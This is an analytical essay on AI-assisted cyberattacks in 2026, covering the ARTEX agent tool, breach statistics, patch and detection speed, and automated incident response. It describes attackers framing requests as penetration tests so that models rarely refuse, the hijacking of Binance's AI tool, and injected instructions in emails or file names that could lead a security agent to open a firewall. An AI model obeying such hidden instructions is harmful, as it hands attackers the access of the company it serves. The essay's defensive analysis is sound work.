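The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It let an intruder skip two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code sent to a phone) that many services require after the password. The programmer had written an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have. Automated testing tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss mistakes like this. A language model can compare what the code does with what the programmer seems to have intended.

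Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit. It didn't think the model was Gemini, so it had no record of the attackers' requests and relied on the exploit's code. The code read like a textbook example, with long explanations and detailed help menus. It also included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Official scores normally come after somebody reports a flaw, and a criminal has little reason to grade a secret one, so the score is good evidence that a model wrote the script. The evidence that a model also found the flaw is weaker, because it rests on the type of mistake, which a person reading the code could have noticed too.

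Google discovered the exploit and worked with the tool's maker to get the flaw fixed, which Google says "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The exploit bypassed only the second check, so the criminals would still have needed a working password for every victim.

In this case, criminals used AI to build the attack. It was the best public example Martin could have used of criminals doing what he predicted, but it wouldn't have done much to support his claim about speed, because Google doesn't say how long the work took.

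### The attacks of autumn 2026

By the autumn, officials were mostly describing AI as an operator. They most often named ARTEX, a free penetration testing program that appeared in the summer of 2026. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and ARTEX passes it to a language model, which turns it into commands. AI agents then carry out the commands with little further help.

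ARTEX works with almost any model. Cheap DeepSeek models were the most common in the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed, partly because they rarely refused a request presented as a penetration test. The developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and took it offline in October, but copies kept spreading.

The FBI wrote in its first alert, on 13 November, that criminals and states had been using ARTEX since at least August. In some break-ins, they had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, gives two major cases. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. An attack on the backup service of ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing computers, led to attempted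 logins at more than 2,250 of its customers. These were only attempts, so the number of customers harmed may be much lower.

The FBI's figure of three hours fits Martin's forecast of hours instead of weeks, but it applies to "some" intrusions, so it probably describes fast ones. ARTEX attacks internet-facing systems, so none of this shows that AI can win an employee's trust any faster.

Britain's NCSC announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It named ARTEX and five similar tools. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave intruders a foothold that a person or an agent could use later.

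Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had warned in its annual report of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents still to come. Alexander Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. The two statements can both be true, because AI-assisted attacks could rise quickly from a low level, or replace attacks that people used to carry out by hand, without much change in the total.

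The European Commission, the European Union's executive, detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. Its spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name a tool. POLITICO reported that the EU's security team had identified the tool as ARTEX, according to Alexander Martin (2026) in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. The incident reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. At least some of that disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. The Commission had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

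If POLITICO is right, AI was an operator in this attack. The spokesperson's phrase alone could also describe an attack in which AI only built the tools.

### Japan's 830 reports

Japan has the most dramatic numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, which normally receives several reports a day. The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access, lists 166 reports in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from 10 in September to about 52 in October.

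The commission's table counts reports but doesn't record whether the attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved AI tools, but gives no source or reasons for this. ARTEX attacks on Japanese companies make it plausible, but nobody has published the share of breaches that involved AI.

One attack can also produce many reports. If a company gives its customers' data to a contractor that is then hacked, both may have to file one. On 13 November, attackers hit KARTE, a marketing service run by the Japanese company Plaid, which led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If all of those companies filed reports, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

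The rise is probably still real. Jiji Press cites a survey firm's separate count of breaches at cloud service providers, which should be much less inflated by clients reporting the same attack. That count was below 10 a month until the summer and reached 52 in November.

### The FBI's December warning and the missing total

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to all such tools. It said attackers had been running campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses the term "Super Intelligence" where almost everyone else writes AI. The term does not indicate how capable the models were, and many ARTEX users had chosen cheap ones.

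ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools, and that the FBI doesn't say how many incidents there have been. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the developer had taken the program down, so removing it didn't stop its spread. But some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and an attacker can use one panel against hundreds of victims or none.

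There is no reliable total for AI attacks in 2026. Officials have confirmed that AI acted as an operator in real break-ins in several countries, a use of AI that CSIS still described as "largely aspirational" in the spring. But they haven't published enough to show whether such attacks number in the hundreds or the tens of thousands, or what share of all attacks they make up.

### The Binance theft and the PHP flaws

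Two of the autumn's biggest security stories fit these roles less well. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, roughly eleven times what North Korean groups took in April's two big DeFi thefts. The FBI again blamed North Korea, according to The Record's November article *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*.

According to a Futurism report that month, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. In the Jerusalem Post's November article *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

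Segal says AI was the target. The thieves may also have used AI to research employees or prepare for interviews, but the known facts can be explained without it. The largest theft of the year is poor evidence for Martin's claim about speed, since the preparation took even longer than it had at Coinbase in 2019. It supports a warning he didn't give in Fortune, that a company that uses AI aggressively to defend itself also gives attackers something new to hijack. The FBI addressed this danger in December, when it advised companies to require a person's approval before any internal tool that reads outside emails or invoices can make payments or change records, because an attacker can hide instructions in what the tool reads.

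PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's October report *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's December *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

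SC Media UK reported in October, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, that attacks had succeeded against decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation by the 26th. AI helped to find the flaws, but that was research, not an attack. The attacks on the decoys would count as AI attacks only if somebody showed that a model had built or run them. The episode is better evidence of how AI has changed defenders' behaviour, since large organisations restricted their own websites as a precaution.

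### Whether any of this is new

The most serious objection to calling this a new threat comes from the NCSC. In its November post, quoted by Alexander Martin, it wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The AI agents' tools give them no capability that a typical attacker lacks. The agents are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily. Standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC has seen. CSIS had similarly argued in the spring that AI was changing how long attacks take but not what kind of attacks they are.

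If this is right, many companies need to install updates, remove forgotten accounts and protect their logins, as experts have told them to for twenty years, rather than rebuild their defences around AI. A board that spends its budget on AI defences while leaving old servers exposed would be worse off for having listened to Martin. The objection also casts doubt on his example of a model that found a hidden bug in OpenBSD, because the autumn's attackers mostly seem to have used cheap models on weaknesses that anybody could have found.

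The NCSC's account is consistent with Martin's main claim, and is some of the best support for what he said about speed and price. He predicted attacks that were "faster, cheaper and more frequent", and the agency says the new tools work quickly, search exhaustively and are cheap to run at scale.

Faster, cheaper attacks can also make an old weakness more dangerous. Suppose 10,000 companies have each left a password somewhere on the internet, and attackers have time to examine 100 of them a year. Each company then has a 1% chance of having its password found that year. If AI agents can examine 5,000, the chance rises to 50%, although the weakness is the same. The NCSC writes that a forgotten key which might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

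Whether the tools add a new capability also depends on who uses them. A professional criminal could already do most of what ARTEX does. The FBI wrote that people with "minimal technical expertise" can now run complex attacks on many targets at once, which is a new capability for them. CSIS had expected moderately skilled groups to gain the most, because beginners couldn't recognise a model's mistakes. Beginners have less need to do so when an agent tests its own work and tries again.

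The NCSC's statement was about the tools attackers were using in November, not about everything AI can do. A week later, after OpenAI's models had solved the Zero Energy range, the NCSC described a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability. So far, attackers have mostly used weaker models than the ones that solved the range. The autumn's attacks don't yet support Martin's worst fear, that AI attacks will be something other than faster versions of familiar ones.

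### How many recorded flaws attackers exploit

VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November, and attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4%, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The count is already more than double the total for all of 2025, which was 48,150.

If attackers exploited 1.4% of flaws in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026, with seven weeks of the year still to go. The steady percentage therefore doesn't mean that attackers' activity has fallen or stayed level. It means that any one flaw is no more likely to be exploited than before, which helps a company decide what to fix first.

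The calculation assumes that the share is the same in both years, and other counts suggest a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco Talos, the technology company's security research arm, found a 105% rise in recorded flaws in a year and a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. As a share of recorded flaws, additions to that list fell by about a third.

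Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher than the 2025 total. Google itself put the increase at almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*), probably because it compared the same months of each year.

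The number of exploited flaws has risen on every count, with increases ranging from about a third to a little over double. Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly turning selected dangerous flaws into exploits, rather than to a large increase in new zero-days. Its researchers think AI may make it easier to work backwards from published fixes to the flaws they repair, which would fit the NCSC's description of old weaknesses being exploited faster.

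The number of recorded flaws is also an imperfect measure. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks both recorded and exploited flaws, deliberately does not calculate the share exploited. More organisations can now give a flaw an official number, so part of the growth in records comes from changes in record-keeping. That would normally lower the exploited share, since the flaws that previously went unrecorded are probably minor. If VulnCheck is right that the share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has grown as fast as a total inflated by minor ones, so the steady share is less reassuring than it sounds.

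Microsoft's figures offer the best reason for reassurance. Before June, a typical Microsoft release fixed about 100 flaws. Talos counted 975 in September's release and 1,415 in October's, and attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. The number of fixes rose more than tenfold with no matching surge in attacks before the fixes came out. But these figures don't include later attacks, when anyone could study the fixes.

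Flaws that AI finds may be less attractive to attackers than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that figure from VulnCheck in July. VulnCheck also thinks AI accounts for most of the flaws it is now seeing. If AI had found 60% of this year's flaws and attackers exploited 1% of those, they would have to exploit 2% of the rest to bring the average to 1.4%. This rough calculation uses figures several months apart, but it shows how a large number of AI-found flaws that attackers ignore could hide a rise in attacks on other flaws.

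Lists of exploited flaws also miss cases. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. Attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours, and over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws. None of the eight was on the US government's list by 4 December (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). VulnCheck had published many of the flaws itself, and the attacks hit decoys rather than hospitals, but they show that exploitation can be well under way before the flaws appear on the best-known list.

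The lists count each flaw once, however often attackers use it. A PHP flaw that could affect most of the world's websites counts the same as a flaw in a program with fifty users. An intruder who logs in with a forgotten password, as the NCSC describes, may not exploit any recorded flaw. The 1.4% would therefore leave out much of what AI agents did in the autumn.

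## Whether companies are ready, and how to respond faster

The FBI has described break-ins that took under three hours. A company that needs a week to notice an intruder is too slow for those, but Martin doesn't say how fast a company would have to be to count as ready. The headline, which claims that most companies aren't ready, includes no threshold either.

We can test the claim by measuring how long a company takes to install fixes, detect intruders, and contain them, which means cutting them off before they reach anything else of value. Installing fixes quickly keeps some attackers out, and fast detection and containment limit the damage from those who get in.

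### How long companies take to install fixes

For the 2026 edition of its annual report on data breaches, the American telecoms company Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with security flaws that the US government lists as exploited, which are among the most urgent to fix. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

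That median presumably leaves out the flaws that organisations never finished fixing, which were about three quarters of the total. If so, the typical flaw stayed open longer than 43 days.

Companies may have fixed about as many of these flaws as before, even though the share they fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The median organisation had 16 to fix, up from 11, and 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 both come to about four. This is only a rough calculation, because the percentages may not describe the median organisation. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, sounds sympathetic to the companies in IT Brew's *By the numbers*: "It’s very easy to think, ‘Why can’t people just patch faster?’"

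Verizon's data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026), so they don't reflect this year's AI models. Companies were already falling behind before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Record reported that in spring 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly discovered flaws. Microsoft's 1,400 fixes in October suggest that the wave has begun.

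Security companies benefit when such figures look bad. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of how companies fixed them. But its customers pay to track their flaws, so the average company may well be slower to fix them than Qualys's customers. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports the same struggle, but its conclusion that companies have a "critical need" for exposure management, which Tenable sells, is less trustworthy than the figures.

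Vendors' opinion surveys are weaker evidence. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from a firm that sells AI-based defences, reports that 87% of security professionals are seeing more AI-driven threats and that few feel ready to stop them. Such surveys measure how worried people are, and respondents often can't know whether an attacker used AI. Darktrace treats a malicious email of more than 1,000 characters as probably written by a language model, though many human fraudsters also write long emails.

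### The British government's figures

The British government has less to sell. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers 2,112 businesses that answered questions between August and December 2025. Its results differ greatly by size of company:

| What the business has | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
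| A policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| A formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Two-factor authentication for at least some access | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Action in all ten areas of the government's security guidance | 3% | 13% | 30% |

These are policies and plans, which are weak evidence of how fast a company acts. A firm with a 14-day policy may take two months, as Verizon's figures suggest many do. A response plan also might not work when the company needs it.

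The average for all businesses mostly reflects very small ones. Only 3% of the smallest firms had an IT specialist looking after their security, and the owner or chief executive often did the job. Martin's advice not to wait for "vendors or a third party" is of little use to them. Even among medium-sized businesses, 70% pay an outside company for security, so for most of them being ready means choosing a good supplier.

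The headline is nevertheless well supported. Two thirds of British businesses have no policy of installing updates within two weeks, and a model can now sometimes turn a published fix into an exploit within a day. Most large businesses do have such a policy, but most of them would probably still fail a standard measured in hours. The evidence doesn't come from Martin, and it mainly covers one country's policies and one set of companies' repairs, but both support the headline.

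Being unready has cost most companies very little so far. Of the businesses that had noticed a breach or attack, half put the cost of the most disruptive one at £0, and only 5% put it above about £4,000. DSIT warns that a survey of this size misses rare disasters, and the interviews ended before this year's attacks. Still, a small shop owner who read those figures in 2025 and spent money on something other than security wasn't being foolish. To persuade that owner, Martin has to argue that attacks will get worse.

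### The attackers' clocks

Mandiant, Google's investigations business, publishes a measure of attackers' speed that people often cite as evidence of AI's effect. The measure, time to exploit, is the time between the release of a fix for a vulnerability and the vulnerability's first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

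A few long-running zero-days can move the mean a great deal, so a mean of minus 7 days doesn't show that attackers exploit the typical flaw a week before its fix. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is then minus 7 days, although a company that installed every fix within four days would have been safe from nine of the ten.

The dates also make AI an unlikely explanation for most of the fall. The mean fell by 70 days in total, but 64 of those days were lost by 2024, and no model could solve AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025. An increase in zero-day attacks is enough to explain a negative mean, whether people or AI found the flaws. AI may be speeding up attacks on published fixes now, but that effect would have to appear in the 2026 figures.

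Fast updates still help even if attackers, on average, exploit flaws before a fix exists. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before there was a fix, and three more did so afterwards. A company that updated at once was still exposed to the earliest attackers, but it kept out the later ones.

Mandiant also measured attacks in which one gang breaks in and hands its access to a second, which might steal data or lock the victim's files for ransom. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

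Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so the access is ready before the second group does anything. This is how a hand-off can take 22 seconds, which is too short to negotiate a sale. It requires a business arrangement between the criminals and some ordinary automation, but not AI. Hand-offs of this kind appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025.

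Defenders also have more time than the 22-second figure implies. In one case, the company had about 70 minutes to stop the attack between the first infection and the earliest sign of the second gang working in the network by hand. The gang went on to destroy the company's backups and lock its machines.

A newer case better shows how AI affects the time an attack takes. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. The instructions were rudimentary, but the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. A skilled person might have done it as quickly, but the attacker apparently had to do very little during that time and could have been attacking someone else.

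### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a network before being detected. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, which seems odd if attackers are speeding up, but Kutscher thinks intruders have become better at hiding. Spies and North Koreans hired under false identities want to stay for months, and the median dwell time for both was 122 days.

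A short dwell time isn't always good news. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it locks the files, so a gang that finishes in a day lowers the median even if the victim's defences did nothing. Mandiant's figures cover only companies that called in its investigators.

Companies got better at noticing intruders on their own. In 2025 they were the first to find evidence of a break-in in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and they took about nine days. When an outsider had to tell them, the median was 25 days. But the FBI's fastest cases took three hours. An intruder that quick, with or without AI, could have finished before a typical company noticed anything.

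How quickly Coinbase has responded to attacks has depended on the kind of attack. In 2019 its response times were "measured in minutes", Martin writes. In the bribery case, it took 136 days and a ransom demand for the company to learn the full extent of the attack. A faster alarm for malicious software would have helped little, because the support workers involved seemed to be doing their jobs.

### Responding at machine speed

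Martin calls rebuilding incident response the most critical of his recommendations, but he describes it only briefly. He revives an old slogan, "Assume compromise", and warns that an AI attacker "may not pause to sleep, strategize, or second-guess." The work roughly consists of preparing for an intruder who is already inside, deciding what automated systems may cut off without human approval, and keeping some decisions for people.

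A company that assumes an intruder is already inside its network gives each employee and program as little access as possible, so that one stolen password exposes little. It keeps backups under separate logins, because ransomware gangs now target backups first. It also keeps its logs for longer. Kutscher describes spies who stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, which leaves investigators unable to tell how such an intruder got in. He also advises treating minor malware alerts as urgent, since the attackers behind a trivial infection may hand their access to another group.

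Deciding in advance what a machine may cut off is harder, because a mistake can do as much harm as an attack. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained the problem in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026). An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and failed attempts usually have few consequences. A defender's program acts on systems that people are using, with no such signal when it has prevented something. A bad update can take down remote access for the whole staff. Chismon wrote that some directors would see little difference between that and a successful attack, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone" (quoted in Alexander Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

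Chismon's point is a better objection to Philip Martin's optimism about defenders than the usual one, that attackers need only a single flaw. Even if both sides have the same model, the defender can't use it as freely. Recent experience also supports Chismon. Johnson writes that outages worrying American policymakers appear to have come partly from the rush to install fixes for flaws that AI had found.

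Chismon suggests judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one employee's laptop is a good candidate for automation because it affects one person and someone can reconnect it in minutes, whereas shutting down a hospital's patient records is a terrible one. Reversibility is a reason for an exchange like Coinbase to delay withdrawals, since it can release a paused withdrawal an hour later but can't take back coins that have left.

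People should still make the decisions that are hard to undo or that somebody has to answer for, such as shutting down a whole service, wiping machines that may hold evidence, paying a ransom and telling customers about the attack. Making these decisions in two seconds has little benefit, provided that an automatic measure has already stopped the intruder from spreading.

### An illustrative example

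Suppose a monitoring program raises an alert about an infected laptop. The times in the table, in minutes, are illustrative.

| Step | Ordinary chain | Analyst may act alone | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert waits for someone to read it | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Checking whether it is real | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Finding a manager to approve | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnecting the laptop | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 2 |

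One gang needed 70 minutes after infection to start work by hand. If the alert came at the moment of infection, the ordinary approval chain would disconnect the laptop ten minutes too late. An analyst allowed to act alone would disconnect it with 30 minutes to spare, and an automatic system with 68. Changing the approval rule would therefore save 40 minutes without any new technology, and automation would save another 38.

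If nobody reads alerts between six in the evening and eight in the morning, the first step can take 14 hours, and giving analysts permission to act alone doesn't help when none are on duty. A company then needs a night shift or some automatic action. The fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took a little over five hours, so this overnight gap is probably the most dangerous one for an ordinary company.

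Suppose the automatic system judges 10,000 events a day and mistakes 1% of the harmless ones for attacks. Since nearly all events are harmless, it will wrongly disconnect about 100 laptops or accounts every day. If there are also five real attacks a day and it catches them all, about 95% of its shutdowns will still be mistakes. If each mistake interrupts half an hour of work, the company will lose about 50 working hours a day. Someone will turn the system off within a week because of these interruptions.

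Getting down to one mistake a day requires a false alarm rate of 0.01%. One way to achieve that is to act only when two separate warning signs appear. If each is wrong 1% of the time and they are independent, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 events. In practice they won't be fully independent, because an administrator doing emergency repairs at midnight may well set off both. Waiting for a second sign also lets some real attacks through. A company might therefore require one sign for mild measures, such as asking the user to log in again, and two before disconnecting anything.

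An attacker can also exploit automatic shutdowns. If several failed logins lock an account, somebody who knows the security team's usernames can lock out the whole team just before attacking. Incident responders need a way to log in that the automatic system can't block.

### What Coinbase says it does

Coinbase says dedicated AI agents review every line of its code before release (EconoTimes, *Coinbase Says AI Agents Review Every Line Before Code Deployment*, 2026). In an interview on 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that companies should plan for the possibility that malicious software reaches employees, and that defenders have to use AI because attackers do. His security chief had written something similar in May.

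A model is probably most useful for reviewing code before release. The company can then fix mistakes without rushing, before customers depend on the code or attackers see it, and so avoid the backlog that open-source maintainers face.

EconoTimes gives no figures for how many flaws Coinbase's AI review agents find or miss, so it's hard to say how well they work. A model can read every line of code and still miss mistakes. Coinbase also uses AI agents to develop software. If similar models write and review the same code, the reviewing model may miss the kinds of mistakes the writing model makes, so a human reviewer or a quite different tool would still be useful.

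The review also would not have prevented either of Coinbase's best-known attacks. The 2019 attack exploited flaws in Firefox, and the other relied on bribery. Armstrong's assumption that malicious software may reach employees is more relevant to an attack like the one in 2019, which Coinbase stopped by detecting and containing it quickly.

### What the NCSC advises

In November 2026 the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in response to the rise in attacks with tools such as ARTEX. It advised applying standard good practice diligently, along with modern approaches such as zero trust, in which a network checks every request, even those from inside it. It also warned that future tools may be quieter than today's and so harder to detect.

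The NCSC's advice of 1 December, after OpenAI's models had solved Zero Energy, was more urgent. It wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. The NCSC also thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet official standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

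The agency wants companies to start with whatever is reachable from the internet. They should remove anything that doesn't need to be there and install fixes for the rest "within hours (rather than days)". For each exposed system, they should ask whether they know it is there, whether they maintain it fast enough, whether they would notice suspicious activity on it, and whether they could isolate and restore it. If nobody can update or monitor an old system, the company should plan to replace or disconnect it, and until then assume an intruder may already be inside. For the rest of the network, the agency recommends stronger logins, tested backups and rehearsals of incident response.

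The order of these steps makes the demand for fixes within hours less unrealistic than the median of 43 days suggests. Suppose a company has 200 systems exposed to the internet and its staff can update 20 a day, so updating them all takes ten days. If 170 don't need the internet and the company disconnects them from it, staff can update the remaining 30 in a day and a half at the same pace. The 170 still need updates, but an attacker can no longer reach them directly from outside.

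Installing fixes within hours also conflicts with the cool-down period that Martin recommends for borrowed code, and it leaves less time to test whether an update breaks something. A company could reasonably accept that risk for a firewall exposed to the internet but not for its payroll software.

### Basic measures or new methods

The NCSC says good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, which seems to leave little need for Martin's rebuilding. Some evidence besides the agency's own experience supports its statement. Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, access control, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. According to the NCSC (2024), businesses that hold it were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Certified companies are probably more careful in other ways too, which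 would account for part of the difference. But even a much smaller effect would justify such basic measures.

Few companies have taken these steps. DSIT found that 24% of businesses had controls in all five areas and only 5% said they held the certificate. Just before the November advice, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Most companies would gain more from two-factor authentication than from an AI system that watches their network. Martin, whose company took these steps long ago, doesn't mention two-factor authentication.

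The argument for new methods is that basic measures can't stop every attack. A company can't install a fix that doesn't exist yet, so an attacker with a zero-day can get in even when every system is up to date. The company then has to notice and contain the intruder. Zero Energy followed much of the standard advice, and two models still took control of it, though nobody was there to stop them. As models like these spread, statements about the attacks of autumn 2026 will become less reliable as a guide to the attacks of 2027.

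The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Installing fixes within hours is basic advice, but hardly anyone can follow it with old methods, because it takes automatic testing, automatic installation and a quick way to undo a bad update. Martin wants companies to rebuild their incident response, and the NCSC wants them to rehearse it. The agency also tells them to assume compromise, at least for old exposed systems that nobody can update or monitor. The two sides differ mainly on how far to rely on AI. Martin wants companies to use it "aggressively", while Chismon thinks autonomous AI defence isn't ready to be relied on and suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

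Chismon has the better argument for most companies at present, and Martin's advice suits the minority that have the basics in place and people to supervise the models. That minority is small, since only 30% of large British businesses had acted in all ten areas of the official guidance. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC is itself building a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would look for weaknesses and defend against attacks without necessarily needing human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC expects fully autonomous attacks to leave less opportunity for detection and response.

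Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that feeds such fires. Companies that replace their old systems, whether before or after an attack, may end up safer. That is a reasonable hope for companies that survive, though a small business may have to close after an attack.

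### Defensive AI as a way in

If companies follow Martin's advice to use AI aggressively, attackers will have more company tools to hijack, as the Binance thieves did. Defenders have an advantage because they can give a model the company's code, its logs and the power to act, but anyone who takes control of that model gets all of this at once.

An AI security tool is particularly exposed because it has to read what attackers send. Attackers can hide instructions in emails, web requests and file names, and the model may follow them as if they came from its owner. The result would be a bad summary if the tool can only write summaries, but a tool that can change firewall rules might open the network to attackers.

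Officials have been warning about this all year. Guidance from Britain, the United States and three allies covers AI agents that have too much access and act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC later recommended an emergency shutdown, tightly managed access and a log of what each agent does, as reported in CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* lists relying too much on automation as another risk, which is hard to avoid if a company bought the tool because it was short of staff.

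Few companies seem prepared. When DSIT surveyed British businesses, about 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of those had any practices for managing the security risks.

A company can reduce the danger by separating reading from acting. One model reads the suspicious email and can only choose from a short list of responses, such as "isolate this laptop" or "ask a person". A simple program without a language model carries out the choice and rejects anything that isn't on the list. An attacker who fools the model can then cause a false alarm or suppress a real one, but can't use it to copy the customer database. This defense is less flexible, so it may fail against the kind of unfamiliar attack that Martin fears most.
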